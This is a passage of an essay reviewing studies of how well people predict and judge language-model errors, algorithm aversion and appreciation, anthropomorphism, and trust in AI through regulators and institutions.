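In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) asked participants to guess how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. They then showed participants how the model had answered a different question and let them revise their guess. They collected 18,972 of these judgements, using questions from 79 tasks that ranged from law to logic puzzles.

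For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing a model's answer to one didn't change people's expectations about the other. People don't assume, for example, that a model that knows about a television comedy can do arithmetic. They did generalise between some questions, and a wrong answer about chemistry made them doubt the model's knowledge of metabolism. These generalisations followed a pattern that BERT, a small language model, could partly predict.

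These inferences can make a more capable model less useful. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can answer only arithmetic questions and another that can also do advanced calculus but not basic calculus. A user who understands the simple model's limits will give it only arithmetic and get only right answers. If she sees the other model do advanced calculus, she will probably trust it with basic calculus too. With 100 questions of each kind, she gets 200 right answers and 100 wrong ones. This is worse than 100 right answers and no wrong ones if wrong answers do enough harm.

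Vafa and colleagues scored eight models at different stakes. If a person thinks the model will answer correctly with probability *b*, the score is *b* when it does and α × (1 − *b*) when it doesn't, so a larger α puts more weight on recognising errors. A user who relies on a model only when she is at least 99% sure has an α of 99. With scores rescaled so that 1 was the best possible, GPT-4 ranked first for users who needed to be only 50% sure (0.569) and last for users who needed to be 99% sure (0.379).

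This result is weaker than it sounds. The best model for the most cautious users scored 0.392, so the gap was tiny, and GPT-4 still came first for users who needed to be 90% sure. The researchers also used BERT to predict what people would believe instead of asking them. Their data are better evidence of how people generalise than of which models mislead them most.

Dreyfuss and Raux gave 414 school mathematics problems to ChatGPT 3.5. It got 82% right, compared with 67% for the average person. It failed about a fifth of the problems whether people found them easy or hard. They then paid 911 people to predict its answers accurately and 222 others to predict the answers of a randomly chosen person.

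On average, people gave ChatGPT an 80% chance of success, which was almost exactly right. But they put its chances at about 90% on the problems people find easiest and 65% on the hardest, when its actual success rate hardly varied. They predicted other people's performance much better than ChatGPT's, and the argument that a different kind of intelligence is hard to trust depends on that comparison.

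The results only partly support the premise that people judge AI by their common sense about other people. Participants answered exactly 100% in 43% of guesses about ChatGPT and 14% of guesses about people, so some may have been thinking of a calculator. But the people most optimistic about human test-takers lowered their guesses for harder problems at nearly the same rate as people judging ChatGPT. This suggests that many people think of ChatGPT as someone who is very good at mathematics.

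*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) similarly found in another experiment that participants expected an AI's different abilities to go together, and kept expecting this after seeing evidence against it.

Such habits can make people trust AI too little as well as too much. Dreyfuss and Raux also studied Dewey, a chatbot that gives parenting advice and is usually accurate. They showed 905 current or expectant parents some of its real mistakes. If someone asks which car seat to buy, answers about where to install the seat and about baby food are both useless, but the one about baby food is also bizarre. Parents who saw the more bizarre mistakes lost more trust in Dewey, and 39% of them chose a link to it afterwards, compared with 49% of those who saw mistakes a person might make. The baby food answer would suggest that something was badly wrong with a human adviser, but it was only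 one of Dewey's occasional errors.

### Telling right answers from wrong ones

People who can't predict a model's errors might still recognise them when they read its answers. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 301 Americans. Each participant read a model's answers to 40 questions, usually with an explanation, and estimated the chance that each answer was correct.

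With the models' ordinary explanations, participants rated a randomly chosen right answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one about 59% or 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The models' internal probabilities, which users don't normally see, were higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time. Participants had more confidence in answers with longer explanations, but the extra length didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

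Participants also tended to overestimate the models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions. The researchers had deliberately picked many questions on which the models were unsure, so the models got only about half of these right. Someone who expected the models' usual accuracy would therefore have overestimated it in this test. Participants' poor ability to tell right answers from wrong ones is harder to explain this way, but it may not be specific to AI. Most participants knew little about the subjects and might have done just as badly with explanations by human experts, which Steyvers and colleagues didn't test.

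Participants in the study interpreted expressions of doubt sensibly, and had less confidence in answers that began with "I am not sure". In a simulation that matched this wording to a model's internal confidence, people's ratings followed the model's accuracy more closely. Common sense about how people express doubt can therefore work for AI if developers make a model sound unsure when it is likely to be wrong.

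### Errors on easy tasks

In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) judge common sense more favourably than Dreyfuss and Raux do. They tested 32 models on additions, anagrams, geography, science and practical tasks such as reformatting a list. In nearly every case, the models made more mistakes on problems people would expect to be hard. The results may differ because Zhou and colleagues used a much wider range of problems. Their additions involved numbers of one to 100 digits, while Dreyfuss and Raux used only school mathematics.

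Zhou and colleagues found almost no level of difficulty at which the models were safe to rely on. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on problems of medium or high difficulty, and it still failed some very simple ones. It also hardly ever declined to answer. People asked to check the models' answers often accepted wrong ones. They checked reliably only on easy additions and many of the anagrams, where anyone can confirm the answer.

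All these experiments used models from 2024 or earlier, and Zhou and colleagues left out models that use sophisticated reasoning techniques. Some of the apparent errors on easy tasks were also caused by faulty questions and answer keys. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) corrected these in a set of simple benchmarks, and on one of them the average number of errors per model fell from 56 to 10. Almost every model still made mistakes on almost every benchmark.

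Newer models are better, but their performance can still be uneven in ways people wouldn't expect. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) tested instructions about the number of words in an answer. GPT-5 followed them 96% of the time by the usual measure and 88% by a stricter measure of consistency. For Qwen3-32B, a smaller model, the figure fell from 83% to 40%. *Beyond accuracy*, a 2026 study of models as tools for medical assessment, gave each of twelve models the same job three times. Several models that were flawless on one run failed completely on another. People wouldn't expect a human examiner who marked a set of papers perfectly one day to be unable to do it the next.

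Asking the model which problems are hard may not help either. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) tested models on a graduate economics exam, with irrelevant details added to some of the problems. The details lowered accuracy by about 13 percentage points on average, and by the most on problems the models had rated as easy. The models could identify the hardest problems, but their ratings of the rest had little relation to how often they solved them. The internal probabilities that Steyvers and colleagues used were more informative, but most users can't see them.

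### A checker with time for 100 cases

Suppose a benefits office uses a language model to decide 1,000 claims, and ten of its decisions are wrong. An employee has time to review 100 of the 1,000 decisions. She sensibly picks the ones that look hardest, and we can assume she recognises every mistake she sees.

| | Errors cluster in hard-looking cases | Errors are spread evenly |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the 100 cases she reviews | 9 | about 1 |
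| Errors in the 900 cases she doesn't review | 1 | about 9 |
| Error rate in the cases she doesn't review | about 0.1% | 1% |

If the model's ten errors cluster where a person's would, a reviewer who checks 100 of the 1,000 cases may catch nine of the errors. If they are spread evenly, she should expect to catch one, and there is about a one in three chance that she will catch none. She would have to review 900 cases to expect to catch nine.

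Her review could also give her false confidence. If she finds one mistake among the hardest-looking cases, she may conclude that the easy ones are nearly perfect, which would be a fair conclusion about a human colleague's work. But if the system's errors are spread evenly, the easy cases are wrong as often as the hard ones.

She could protect herself by reviewing 50 hard-looking cases and 50 chosen at random from the rest. If the errors cluster, she will catch only about half of them in each batch of 1,000. But after ten batches she will know which cases to review, because she will have found about 45 errors in the hard-looking cases and three in the random ones. If the errors were spread evenly, she would have found about five in each group.

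Real models probably fall between the two columns. Zhou and colleagues' findings suggest that errors cluster somewhat, with some scattered among easy cases. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* found more clustering. The models answered nearly all the questions correctly, and their mistakes were concentrated in questions that required conditional probability calculations or concerned science that was still changing. A checker who knew this could focus on those kinds of questions. Different models also made the same mistakes on the hardest questions, so a second model would have been a poor substitute for a human checker.

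### Predicting a mind unlike ours

Some philosophers would say that common sense can also apply to things without human-like minds. In what Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance, we treat something as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want, and expect it to act accordingly. His best-known example is a chess computer. Hardly anyone could predict its moves from its circuits, but an opponent can often predict them by assuming that it wants to win and knows the rules.

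The intentional stance works well for language models much of the time. A host who tells a chatbot that her guest is a vegetarian and asks for a menu can safely predict that it won't suggest beef. Her prediction doesn't depend on whether the chatbot really believes anything about the guest. The chatbot was trained on human text and preferences, so it tends to do what a sensible helper would.

But the stance only lets us predict what a system will do when it is working properly, and people deciding whether to trust a system also need to know when it will fail. Dennett recognised that we can't predict malfunctions this way and have to consider how the system is built. Common sense includes a good deal of knowledge about human error, such as that people make mistakes when they are tired, hurried or out of their depth. Few of these rules apply to a chatbot, so users have to learn new ones.

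People can easily learn to expect some of the mistakes AI systems make, but others still puzzle them. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) notes that image classifiers struggle with poor light, motion blur and half-hidden objects, much as people do, and that people can often predict which images a classifier will get wrong.

Animals are an encouraging precedent. A horse may walk calmly past a lorry and bolt from a plastic bag, which makes little sense to someone who assumes it thinks like a person. Riders learn to expect this. Like Wood's dog handlers, they rely on experience with the animal rather than a theory of its mind.

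Horse riders also have advantages that chatbot users lack. A horse that is afraid of plastic bags this year will probably be afraid of them next year, and other riders can warn a beginner about horses in general. A horse also shows its fear in its ears and posture before it bolts, whereas a chatbot may write just as fluently when it is about to make a mistake. Because a chatbot writes like a person, its users have less reason to think they need to learn about it.

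### How fast people learn, and what updates undo

*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) argues that the value of an uneven system depends on both its average quality and whether its users can find out where it is reliable. Users learn this from feedback, but experiments suggest they learn slowly.

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reports an experiment in which 240 people each made 30 decisions about whether to accept a simulated AI's work. The AI checked grammar, planned trips and answered questions about pictures, with a different accuracy for each task. Participants revised their beliefs about the AI in the right direction, but only about half as much as an ideal learner would using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence.

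For example, suppose a user has seen a system succeed in eight of ten attempts, so she expects it to be right 80% of the time. She then sees it succeed in only five of the next ten. An ideal learner would combine the two records, for 13 successes in 20, and lower her estimate to 65%. Someone who adjusted half as much would lower it only to 72.5%.

Participants also carried their beliefs from one task to the next. Someone whose estimate was ten points higher at the end of the first task started the second about three or four points higher. Biswas and colleagues treat this as a mistake, since a rational user would start afresh. That seems too strict, because the AI was the same in both tasks, and if a system's abilities are correlated at all, its performance on one task is some evidence about its performance on another. The mistake is to carry over more than the evidence supports, and a user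 can't easily know how much that is.

In one experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux gave people more practice by having them choose 60 times between a person and an AI, and showing them each time whether their choice succeeded. People got 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones right, while the AI got 66% of each right. At the end, 34% of the 59 participants who met the AI as "Morgan", a chatbot with a human-like logo, still chose it for everything, compared with 15% of the 58 who met it as a "black box". In the Morgan group, 55% made the best choice, using people for easy problems and the AI for hard ones, compared with 73% in the black box group.

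So most people did learn, and they learned better when the AI looked less like a person. The groups were small, though, and in an earlier version with 309 people, the black box made no difference to how many made the best choice. People who overused the AI also lost few right answers, far fewer than if they had refused to use it. Someone who used the AI for ten problems of each kind could expect about 13.2 right answers out of 20, compared with 14.4 for the best choice and 10.1 for using people throughout.

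Feedback is slower outside the laboratory. Suppose a clerk uses a chatbot for the same task five times a day, and it is wrong 1% of the time. It will make about one error a month, which she may not notice. Four or five errors are too few to show a pattern, and the developer may have replaced the model by the time she has seen that many.

A correct lesson about an AI system can become outdated when the system is updated. Many users learned that chatbots couldn't count the letters in a word, a memorable warning against trusting them with easy tasks. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reports that reasoning models now count letters correctly. A user who still relies on that example will be too cautious about spelling, and when she first sees a chatbot count correctly, she may conclude that other easy tasks are safe too.

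In 2019 Gagan Bansal and colleagues showed in experiments that an update that makes an AI system more accurate can make its users perform worse. Users had learned when to overrule the old version, and the new version made errors in cases where they had learned to trust the old one. The same could happen to our clerk. If an update removes ten errors from work she always checks and adds two to work she has stopped checking, the chatbot will be more accurate, but more of its mistakes will get past her.

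## Whether people distrust what does not think as they do

Common sense can mislead people about AI without making them distrust it, so the argument from difference also needs the claim that people find it hard to trust what they can't judge by common sense. Paul Jones (2026) states a popular version in *The psychology behind our anxiety toward black box algorithms*: "We don't understand it, so we don't trust it." Psychologists have tested claims like this mostly by comparing how people respond to a human and to a machine doing the same job.

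### After a machine makes a mistake

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) ran five experiments, each with 206 to 1,036 people. In the first, 361 people acted as admissions officers and predicted how well real business students had done. A statistical model made predictions from the same data. Some participants first saw the model's results for 15 students, some saw their own, some saw both and some saw neither. They all then chose whether to be paid for the model's predictions or their own on ten more students, at a dollar for each prediction within five percentiles of the truth.

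The model was more accurate than people in all five experiments. But people who had watched it make predictions had less confidence in it, and were less likely to choose it, than people who hadn't. This was true even of those who had seen it outperform the human. It also happened when the alternative was a stranger's predictions, so pride in their own judgement can't be the whole explanation.

This result doesn't fit the premise well. People who had never seen the model work were more willing to use it, though it was just as strange to them. Seeing its mistakes put people off. Dietvorst and colleagues give the example of a driver who takes a slower route by mistake. She will probably shrug off the mistake if she chose the route herself, but she may be reluctant to use her GPS again if it gave her the route.

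She may react this way because she expects machines to be nearly perfect. Suppose she is 90% sure that her GPS works properly, and thinks a working one picks a bad route 1% of the time and a faulty one 50% of the time. By Bayes' rule, one bad route should lower her confidence from 90% to about 15%. Suppose also that she is 90% sure that a friend is good at directions, and thinks good navigators go wrong 20% of the time and bad ones 50%. The same mistake should lower her confidence in her friend only to 78%. So she could lose faith in the GPS faster just because she expected too much of it, even if she didn't find it alien. The participants who saw both sets of results don't have this excuse, though, because they could see that the model was the better forecaster.

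*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016), a follow-up with three more studies, found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. A small adjustment gives people some control over the result without making the algorithm think more like a person.

### Reasons people give for resisting AI

De Freitas and colleagues (2023), in *Psychological factors underlying attitudes toward AI tools*, trace resistance to AI to five sources: people can't see how it works (opacity), it seems unfeeling (emotionlessness) or inflexible (rigidity), it acts by itself (autonomy), and it isn't human (group membership).

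Only the objections that AI is emotionless and rigid are clearly about how it thinks. The objection that AI is opaque applies to other people too, and the objection to its autonomy is about how much it gets to decide. A preference for our own kind may have nothing to do with thinking. A woman might refuse a robot carer for her father even if she could predict everything it would do, because she believes a person should look after him.

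Medicine is a good test of these reasons. In 2019 Chiara Longoni, Andrea Bonezzi and Carey Morewedge reported that people were less willing to use healthcare from a machine than from an equally competent human, and would pay less for it. One reason was that people worried the machine would overlook what was unique about them, a concern the researchers called uniqueness neglect. The resistance disappeared when the researchers described the machine's care as personalised, when the patient was somebody else, or when the machine only supported a human's decision.

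People who expect a machine to treat them as an average patient believe that it thinks differently from a doctor, as the premise requires. But they didn't resist its use for another patient, even though it would think in the same way there. They seem to have worried less about the unfamiliar thinking itself than about what it might miss in their own case.

Two critics replied in 2020 that people had preferred the human provider only when the human and the AI had equally good records. When people knew that the AI performed better, they clearly preferred it. In *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute in a compensatory decision*, Longoni and Bonezzi (2020) answered that they had never claimed people always reject medical AI. They argued that patients weigh their dislike of it against other things, such as cost and performance. So both sides accept that a good enough record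 can outweigh the dislike.

People may also overestimate how well they understand human decision-makers, as Cadario and colleagues found with doctors. In 2022 Bonezzi and colleagues suggested a reason. We imagine how we would have made a decision, then attribute that reasoning to people more readily than to algorithms. This makes us feel that we understand the person better, even if we know no more about how they decided. Maria can easily imagine a loan officer worrying about her missed payments, because she would have worried about them, but he may have been thinking about his monthly targets.

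This research supports a weaker version of the premise, that people are reluctant to trust what they *feel* they can't judge. They may feel they can judge a chatbot that writes like a person, just as they feel they can judge a loan officer.

### When people prefer the machine

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, reported a result that seems to contradict Dietvorst and colleagues. Their six experiments used the same weight-of-advice measure as the apartment study. People gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person, although they couldn't see how the algorithm worked.

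Both results can be right. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants became averse to a model after seeing its mistakes, and most were choosing between the model's judgement and their own. Logg and colleagues mostly compared two outside advisers. When they had people choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own, the preference for the algorithm weakened. Experts tend to be more averse to algorithms than non-experts are, according to *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025), perhaps because they have more confidence in their own judgement.

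People who ignore a machine's good advice don't necessarily distrust machines. In one experiment in *What is Human in Judgment* (2026), participants identified aircraft with the help of a decision aid. In the easier rounds, where they could check the answer against a guide, members of the public rejected correct advice 45.1% of the time and US military cadets at West Point 44.4%. But people underuse advice in general, as Logg and colleagues' experiments also showed, so many participants might have rejected a person's correct advice too.

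Three groups of researchers published meta-analyses in 2025, each combining the results of more than 100 studies. They measured people's preferences with a statistic called Cohen's *d*:

*d* = (average response to AI − average response to a human) / standard deviation of the responses.

A negative *d* means people preferred the human. Li, Lai and Wang (2025), in *From Tools to Agents*, found an average *d* of −0.15 across 287 results from 119,358 people. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, found −0.21 across 440 results from 76,142 people.

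These effects are small. If we picked at random one person who responded to AI and one who responded to a human, the first person's response would be the more favourable one 46% of the time for a *d* of −0.15 and 44% of the time for −0.21, compared with 50% if people had no preference. These percentages assume that responses follow a bell curve and are calculated as Φ(*d*/√2), where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a given point.

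The results also vary widely around these averages. Zehnle and colleagues estimate that the true effect in a new study could be anywhere from −1.20, a strong preference for humans, to 0.78, a fairly strong preference for AI.

Qin and colleagues (2025), in *AI aversion or appreciation*, tried to explain these differences using 442 results from 163 studies. Raters judged how capable AI seemed compared with people at each task, and how much the task called for personal treatment. The table shows the average *d* for each combination, taken from the paper's supplement and calculated after the researchers removed eight outliers. The figure in brackets is the chance that a randomly chosen person would respond more favourably to AI than another would to a human.

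| | Little need for personal treatment | More need for personal treatment |
|---|---|---|
| AI seems more capable than people | 0.27 (58%) | −0.43 (38%) |
| AI seems less capable | −0.47 (37%) | −0.36 (40%) |

MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others* reports that people preferred AI only when it seemed more capable than a person and the task didn't need personal treatment, as in forecasting a product's sales. They were reluctant to let AI diagnose skin cancer or recommend films, even though it may do both as well as a person, because they think these tasks call for personal treatment. People can also disagree about the same system, since a recruiter may see sorting job applications as impersonal work while the applicants see it as very personal.

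The ratings came from the researchers' raters and may not match what the participants in each study thought. Even in the combination most favourable to AI, some studies would find a preference for humans. But the pattern is hard to reconcile with the claim that people distrust whatever thinks differently, because a forecasting model is no less alien than a program that recommends films. Raters' judgments of how much each task involved logic and emotion didn't significantly predict when people would prefer AI, so AI's lack of feeling doesn't seem to be the main obstacle.

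One comparison in Zehnle and colleagues' detailed results, *Descriptive Statistics*, is an even bigger problem for the premise. People preferred a human expert to AI (*d* = −0.27) but had no preference between AI and a human non-expert (*d* = 0.01). A non-expert presumably thinks much more like us than an algorithm does, so if people distrusted AI because of how it thinks, they should have preferred the non-expert too.

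Explanations made no clear difference to these results either. The average was −0.22 in studies where the AI came with an explanation and −0.21 in the others, but only 13 of the 440 results involved an explanation. Li and colleagues also found no clear benefit from showing people how an AI system works, but they too had very few results.

Nearly all these studies are limited as tests of the premise because they tell people that advice comes from a human or a machine, which changes many beliefs at once, including those about competence, accountability and cost. A better test would compare trust in two machines with equally good records, one of which reasons in a more familiar way.

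### Advice and decisions

People object less to AI when it leaves the decision to them. In Zehnle and colleagues' data, the average was −0.28 for AI with extensive autonomy and −0.05, close to no preference, for AI with limited autonomy. Li and colleagues found that acceptance was about a third of a standard deviation lower for systems that act than for systems that only advise, after allowing for other differences. This fits the findings that patients accepted a machine that supported a doctor and that forecasters accepted a model they could adjust.

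An AI adviser thinks just as strangely as an AI that makes the decision itself, so the difference in how readily people accept them suggests that people care about keeping control, or about having someone to hold responsible. They may also expect a human to catch the machine's mistakes, but humans don't do this reliably enough to justify that expectation.

The evidence about stakes is unclear, but what is at stake may matter more than how much. Esade's *Not all AI is created equal*, an article about Zehnle and colleagues' work, says that responses are most negative in high-stakes areas such as transport, law and social welfare. Zehnle and colleagues' averages for these areas were −0.80, −0.45 and −0.40, compared with −0.12 for operations and management, but the transport figure comes from only seven results. When they sorted all the tasks by how much was at stake, the gap between high and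 low stakes was small and could have been due to chance. Li and colleagues found lower acceptance for tasks that involved moral judgement or private information, but no clear effect of consequences for other people.

Aversion also seems to be fading. Zehnle and colleagues' average was −0.42 for 2015 to 2019 and −0.12 from 2020 onwards. Li and colleagues estimate that acceptance rises by about 0.02 a year, so an average of −0.15 would reach zero in seven or eight years if the trend continued. But the studies Zehnle and colleagues collected end in 2023, so they provide little evidence about attitudes to the chatbots and agents of 2026.

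### What people say and what they do

People's opinions of AI have improved more than their behaviour towards it. In Zehnle and colleagues' results from 2020 onwards, people judged AI to be about as competent as humans (*d* = 0.02), but their feelings about it (−0.17) and behaviour towards it (−0.19) were still negative. Qin and colleagues also found that people favoured AI more in their attitudes than in their behaviour. Li and colleagues found no significant difference in a simple comparison, but found lower acceptance in behaviour when they controlled for the kinds of systems and tasks.

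"Behaviour" in these meta-analyses often means what people choose in an imagined situation. Only seven of Li and colleagues' 287 results came from a real-world setting. Outside the laboratory, many people use chatbots for advice, even about their health. This is evidence against any claim that strangeness keeps people away from AI, but it is weaker evidence that they trust it.

### Whether seeming human raises trust

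If people distrust what doesn't think as they do, they might trust a machine more when it seems human. In a 2014 experiment by Adam Waytz and colleagues, about 100 people used a driving simulator. Some drove an ordinary car, some had a car that controlled its own steering and speed, and the rest had a car that drove itself in the same way but also had a name (Iris), a gender and a voice. People trusted Iris more than the nameless self-driving car.

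This shows that a human manner can raise trust even when the machine works no better. But the participants knew they weren't in physical danger, and a voice may have made the car seem more competent as well as more human. Later results are mixed. Li and colleagues found that human-like features lowered acceptance when they controlled for other factors, but found no clear effect when they analysed those features alone. Only 18 of their results involved human-like systems. In Zehnle and colleagues' data, human-like AI did slightly better than other AI, but the gap could easily be due to chance.

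The meta-analyses also disagree about robots. Zehnle and colleagues found the strongest aversion to AI described as a robot, with a *d* of −0.83. Ana Valenzuela, one of the researchers, partly blames the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people feel when something looks almost human. Qin and colleagues found that the preference for AI was stronger for physical robots than for algorithms without a body. The two groups may have collected different kinds of robot studies, and Zehnle and colleagues had only 13 results for robots. These findings don't establish that a human appearance raises or lowers trust in general.

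Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, distinguished two ways an AI can seem human. In July and August 2024 they asked 410 Americans to rate ChatGPT's capacity for consciousness, for ten mental states related to intelligence, such as memory and planning, and for ten related to experience, such as fear and happiness. The participants also answered 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer they saw what they thought was ChatGPT's choice and could change their own. The advice actually came from people who had done the task earlier, which let the researchers control its accuracy.

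Participants gave ChatGPT an average of 59 out of 100 for intelligence and 12 for experience. Those who thought it more intelligent took its advice more often, by roughly three percentage points for every ten points of rated intelligence. Those who credited it with more feeling took its advice slightly less often. The correlation between believing it was conscious and taking its advice was −0.10, which is too weak to establish a negative link, but the researchers found strong evidence against a positive one.

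By contrast, participants who thought ChatGPT more conscious also said they trusted its advice more in general, with a correlation of 0.25. So believing that a chatbot has a mind like ours may go with warm feelings about it without making people follow its advice. Colombatto and colleagues also cite earlier work in which human-like features affected reported trust more than behaviour.

People relied on ChatGPT more when they thought it was clever, which counts against the expectation that people rely on a machine to the extent that they see it as a fellow human. But this is only a correlation, since the researchers didn't change anyone's beliefs about ChatGPT. The result also concerns facts about populations, and people might value a capacity for emotion more in an adviser on a divorce.

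### Easy to trust, but hard to trust correctly

The evidence gives limited support to the claim that AI is hard to trust in the way a plane is for a nervous flyer. People are reluctant to rely on some machines, especially after seeing them err or when the machine would make a personal decision by itself. But the reluctance is small on average, and in some cases people prefer the machine, so the premise that people find a different kind of intelligence hard to trust is false as a general claim about psychology.

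The swindler is a better comparison for chatbots. *The Embodied Hijack*, a theoretical paper, reviews evidence that people attribute beliefs and intentions to systems they know are artificial, especially systems that use language and respond to what people say. It also cites research in which users took fluent writing as a sign of understanding. If apparent intelligence leads people to take advice, as Colombatto and colleagues' results suggest, then people could trust a fluent chatbot more than it deserves, even when they are sure that it feels nothing.

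Colombatto and colleagues' experiment also gives a small example of how trust can fail to follow accuracy. Participants got 62.7% of the questions right by themselves, and the advice was right 62.5% of the time. Each question had two possible answers, so whenever a participant and the advice disagreed, one of them was right. Since their overall accuracy was almost equal, the advice must have been right in about half of these disagreements. Participants switched to the advice 58% of the time, although choosing at random would have worked as well. They finished with 63.1% right, which was not a significant improvement, and people who got better advice weren't significantly more likely to take it.

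It would be unfair to call these participants gullible, because they thought they were dealing with ChatGPT, which would probably have known most of the answers. The task didn't tell them which answers were correct, so they had no way to discover that the advice was much worse than they had reason to expect. People who ask a chatbot questions whose answers they can't check are in a similar position, except that they may also be relying on its manner.

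Some users go further and treat a chatbot as a companion. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* warns that if language models lead people to falsely attribute mental states to them, people may mistakenly trust or care about the models. In Colombatto and colleagues' study, the more often people used companion apps such as Replika, the more conscious they thought ChatGPT was, but the less often they took its advice. Becoming attached to a chatbot and relying on it for facts are therefore separate risks.

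## Trust that rests on institutions

People who can't tell a chatbot's right answers from its wrong ones could rely on others to judge it, as they already do with aircraft, medicines and bridges. If this approach works for AI, the public can trust AI without understanding it, provided they have good reason to believe that competent inspectors check AI systems and can stop the dangerous ones.

### How passengers trust an aircraft

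In *The Consequences of Modernity*, Giddens (1990) uses "expert systems" to mean the technical and professional knowledge that organises our surroundings, not the computer programs of the same name. He climbs the stairs at home without fear, although he knows that a house can collapse and knows very little about how architects and builders prevent it. When he drives to the airport, he relies on whoever designed the car, the junctions and the traffic lights, and when he boards the plane, on more experts he will never meet. He says his faith is less in these people than in the knowledge they apply.

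He calls it faith because a passenger can't check the engineering, but this faith has some support. Passengers know from experience that planes usually arrive, and experts test technical knowledge and criticise it in public. Agencies also license machines and monitor aircraft manufacturers.

In US aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes, publishes its findings and can criticise the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the separate agency that certifies aircraft. Engineers and airlines can then correct whatever caused the crash, and passengers benefit without reading the report.

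This arrangement failed with the Boeing 737 MAX. One crashed in October 2018 and another in March 2019, killing 346 people in total, after flight-control software reacted to a faulty sensor by pushing the nose down. Regulators around the world then grounded the aircraft, and American airlines couldn't fly it again until late 2020. The FAA had left much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees. Like Zholia Alemi's patients, the passengers had good reasons for their trust, but it turned out to be misplaced. Passengers can have good grounds for trust without understanding the software, but those grounds are weaker if the manufacturer inspects its own aircraft.

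### Rules, records and visible penalties

Knowles and Richards (2021) apply Giddens's ideas to AI in *The Sanction of Authority*. They start by distinguishing users of AI from the public. Users choose a tool, try it and can stop using it, and most research on trustworthy AI is about them. Members of the public are subject to AI, often without knowing it. The woman whose payments an algorithm sets can't switch to another benefits office, so her distrust puts no commercial pressure on anyone to improve the algorithm.

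A standard model from management research describes how people come to trust a colleague. They judge his ability, benevolence and integrity, decide whether to accept the risk of relying on him, and then act. Knowles and Richards argue that the public can't follow any of these steps with AI. Most people lack the expertise to judge one system, let alone every system that affects them. Deciding whether AI is good for society is also quite different from deciding whether to rely on a colleague for a task. And people who have no choice about a system have no decision to act on.

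They conclude that the public can only trust or distrust AI in general, or what they call "AI-as-an-institution". By this they mean the rules that organisations such as OpenAI or Maria's bank have to follow, and the people and powers that enforce those rules, not the organisations themselves.

Following Giddens, they think an institution needs norms, so that everyone knows what counts as acceptable; power, so that somebody can enforce the norms; and signs that people recognise. A patient can tell from a white coat that she is probably talking to a doctor, but Maria has no comparable sign that her bank's software is fair.

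To make enforcement possible, Knowles and Richards want developers to keep records that outside auditors can check, covering details such as the data a system learned from, the tests it passed and the uses it is fit for. Some researchers compare these records to nutrition labels on food, but Knowles and Richards doubt that the public could interpret the records. They also want regulators to build up something like case law, so that a decision about one system guides decisions about similar ones. Richards has an interest in the proposal because he works at IBM and helped develop records of this kind. But he and Knowles argue firmly that a company's own records aren't enough unless outsiders can check them.

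Finally, the public has to see the rules working. Knowles and Richards want officials to announce it when a regulator finds a harmful system and has it withdrawn. Announcements matter because people can't watch the inspections. Suppose people think a regulator is equally likely to be vigilant or idle, and that a vigilant one announces a penalty in 80% of years and an idle one in 10%. After a year with a penalty, they should be about 89% confident that the regulator is vigilant. After a year without one, their confidence should fall to about 18%, even if there was no penalty because the companies behaved well.

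Knowles and Richards also think that explaining to the public how an AI system works would reduce trust, because it would suggest that people have to check the system themselves instead of relying on institutions to do it. Their claim is almost the opposite of the argument from understanding, but they offer no experiment to support it. It also seems too general, since most of the British jurors wanted at least a partial explanation in recruitment and criminal justice.

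I also doubt the public has to trust AI as a whole. Aviation is one industry with a few large manufacturers, while AI includes loan software, medical scanners and chatbots. People in the Royal Society's dialogue judged each use separately. They could reasonably trust the inspection of medical AI while distrusting whoever oversees AI in policing. Several institutions that each know their own field might deserve more trust than a single institution for all AI.

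### Friends and services

In his 2023 essay *AI and Trust*, Bruce Schneier explains why trust in strangers depends on institutions. We trust a friend because we know her character. We can't get to know every driver, cook and bank clerk we depend on, but we can trust them because laws and technology make them likely to behave. Schneier calls the first kind of trust interpersonal and the second social. An Uber passenger usually knows nothing about her driver, but the company's rules and its record of the trip make it hard for either of them to cheat or attack the other.

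Schneier warns that people will confuse a chatbot, which is a service, with a friend, because it talks like one, remembers what they said and seems to take their side. But a company runs the chatbot and may want it to recommend a product or collect personal information. He therefore wants governments to regulate the companies that control AI.

In Colombatto and colleagues' study, people who thought ChatGPT more conscious didn't follow its advice more often, which is somewhat reassuring. But people may be less careful about what they confide to a chatbot than about which of its claims they believe. Schneier's distinction has practical importance for the man with two medicines. A friend who gave him bad advice would be sorry, while a pharmacist who did so could lose her licence. He needs to know what would happen to the company behind the chatbot if its advice were bad.

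### Whether inspectors understand what they inspect

Trust in institutions still depends on understanding, but the job falls to experts, who may not understand AI systems either. Knowles and Richards write that if nobody can explain to the relevant experts how a system reaches a decision, it should have no part in that decision. Taken literally, this would rule out large language models for most serious decisions, since specialists can trace only part of what such a model does. Maria's bank could still use a simple scoring formula.

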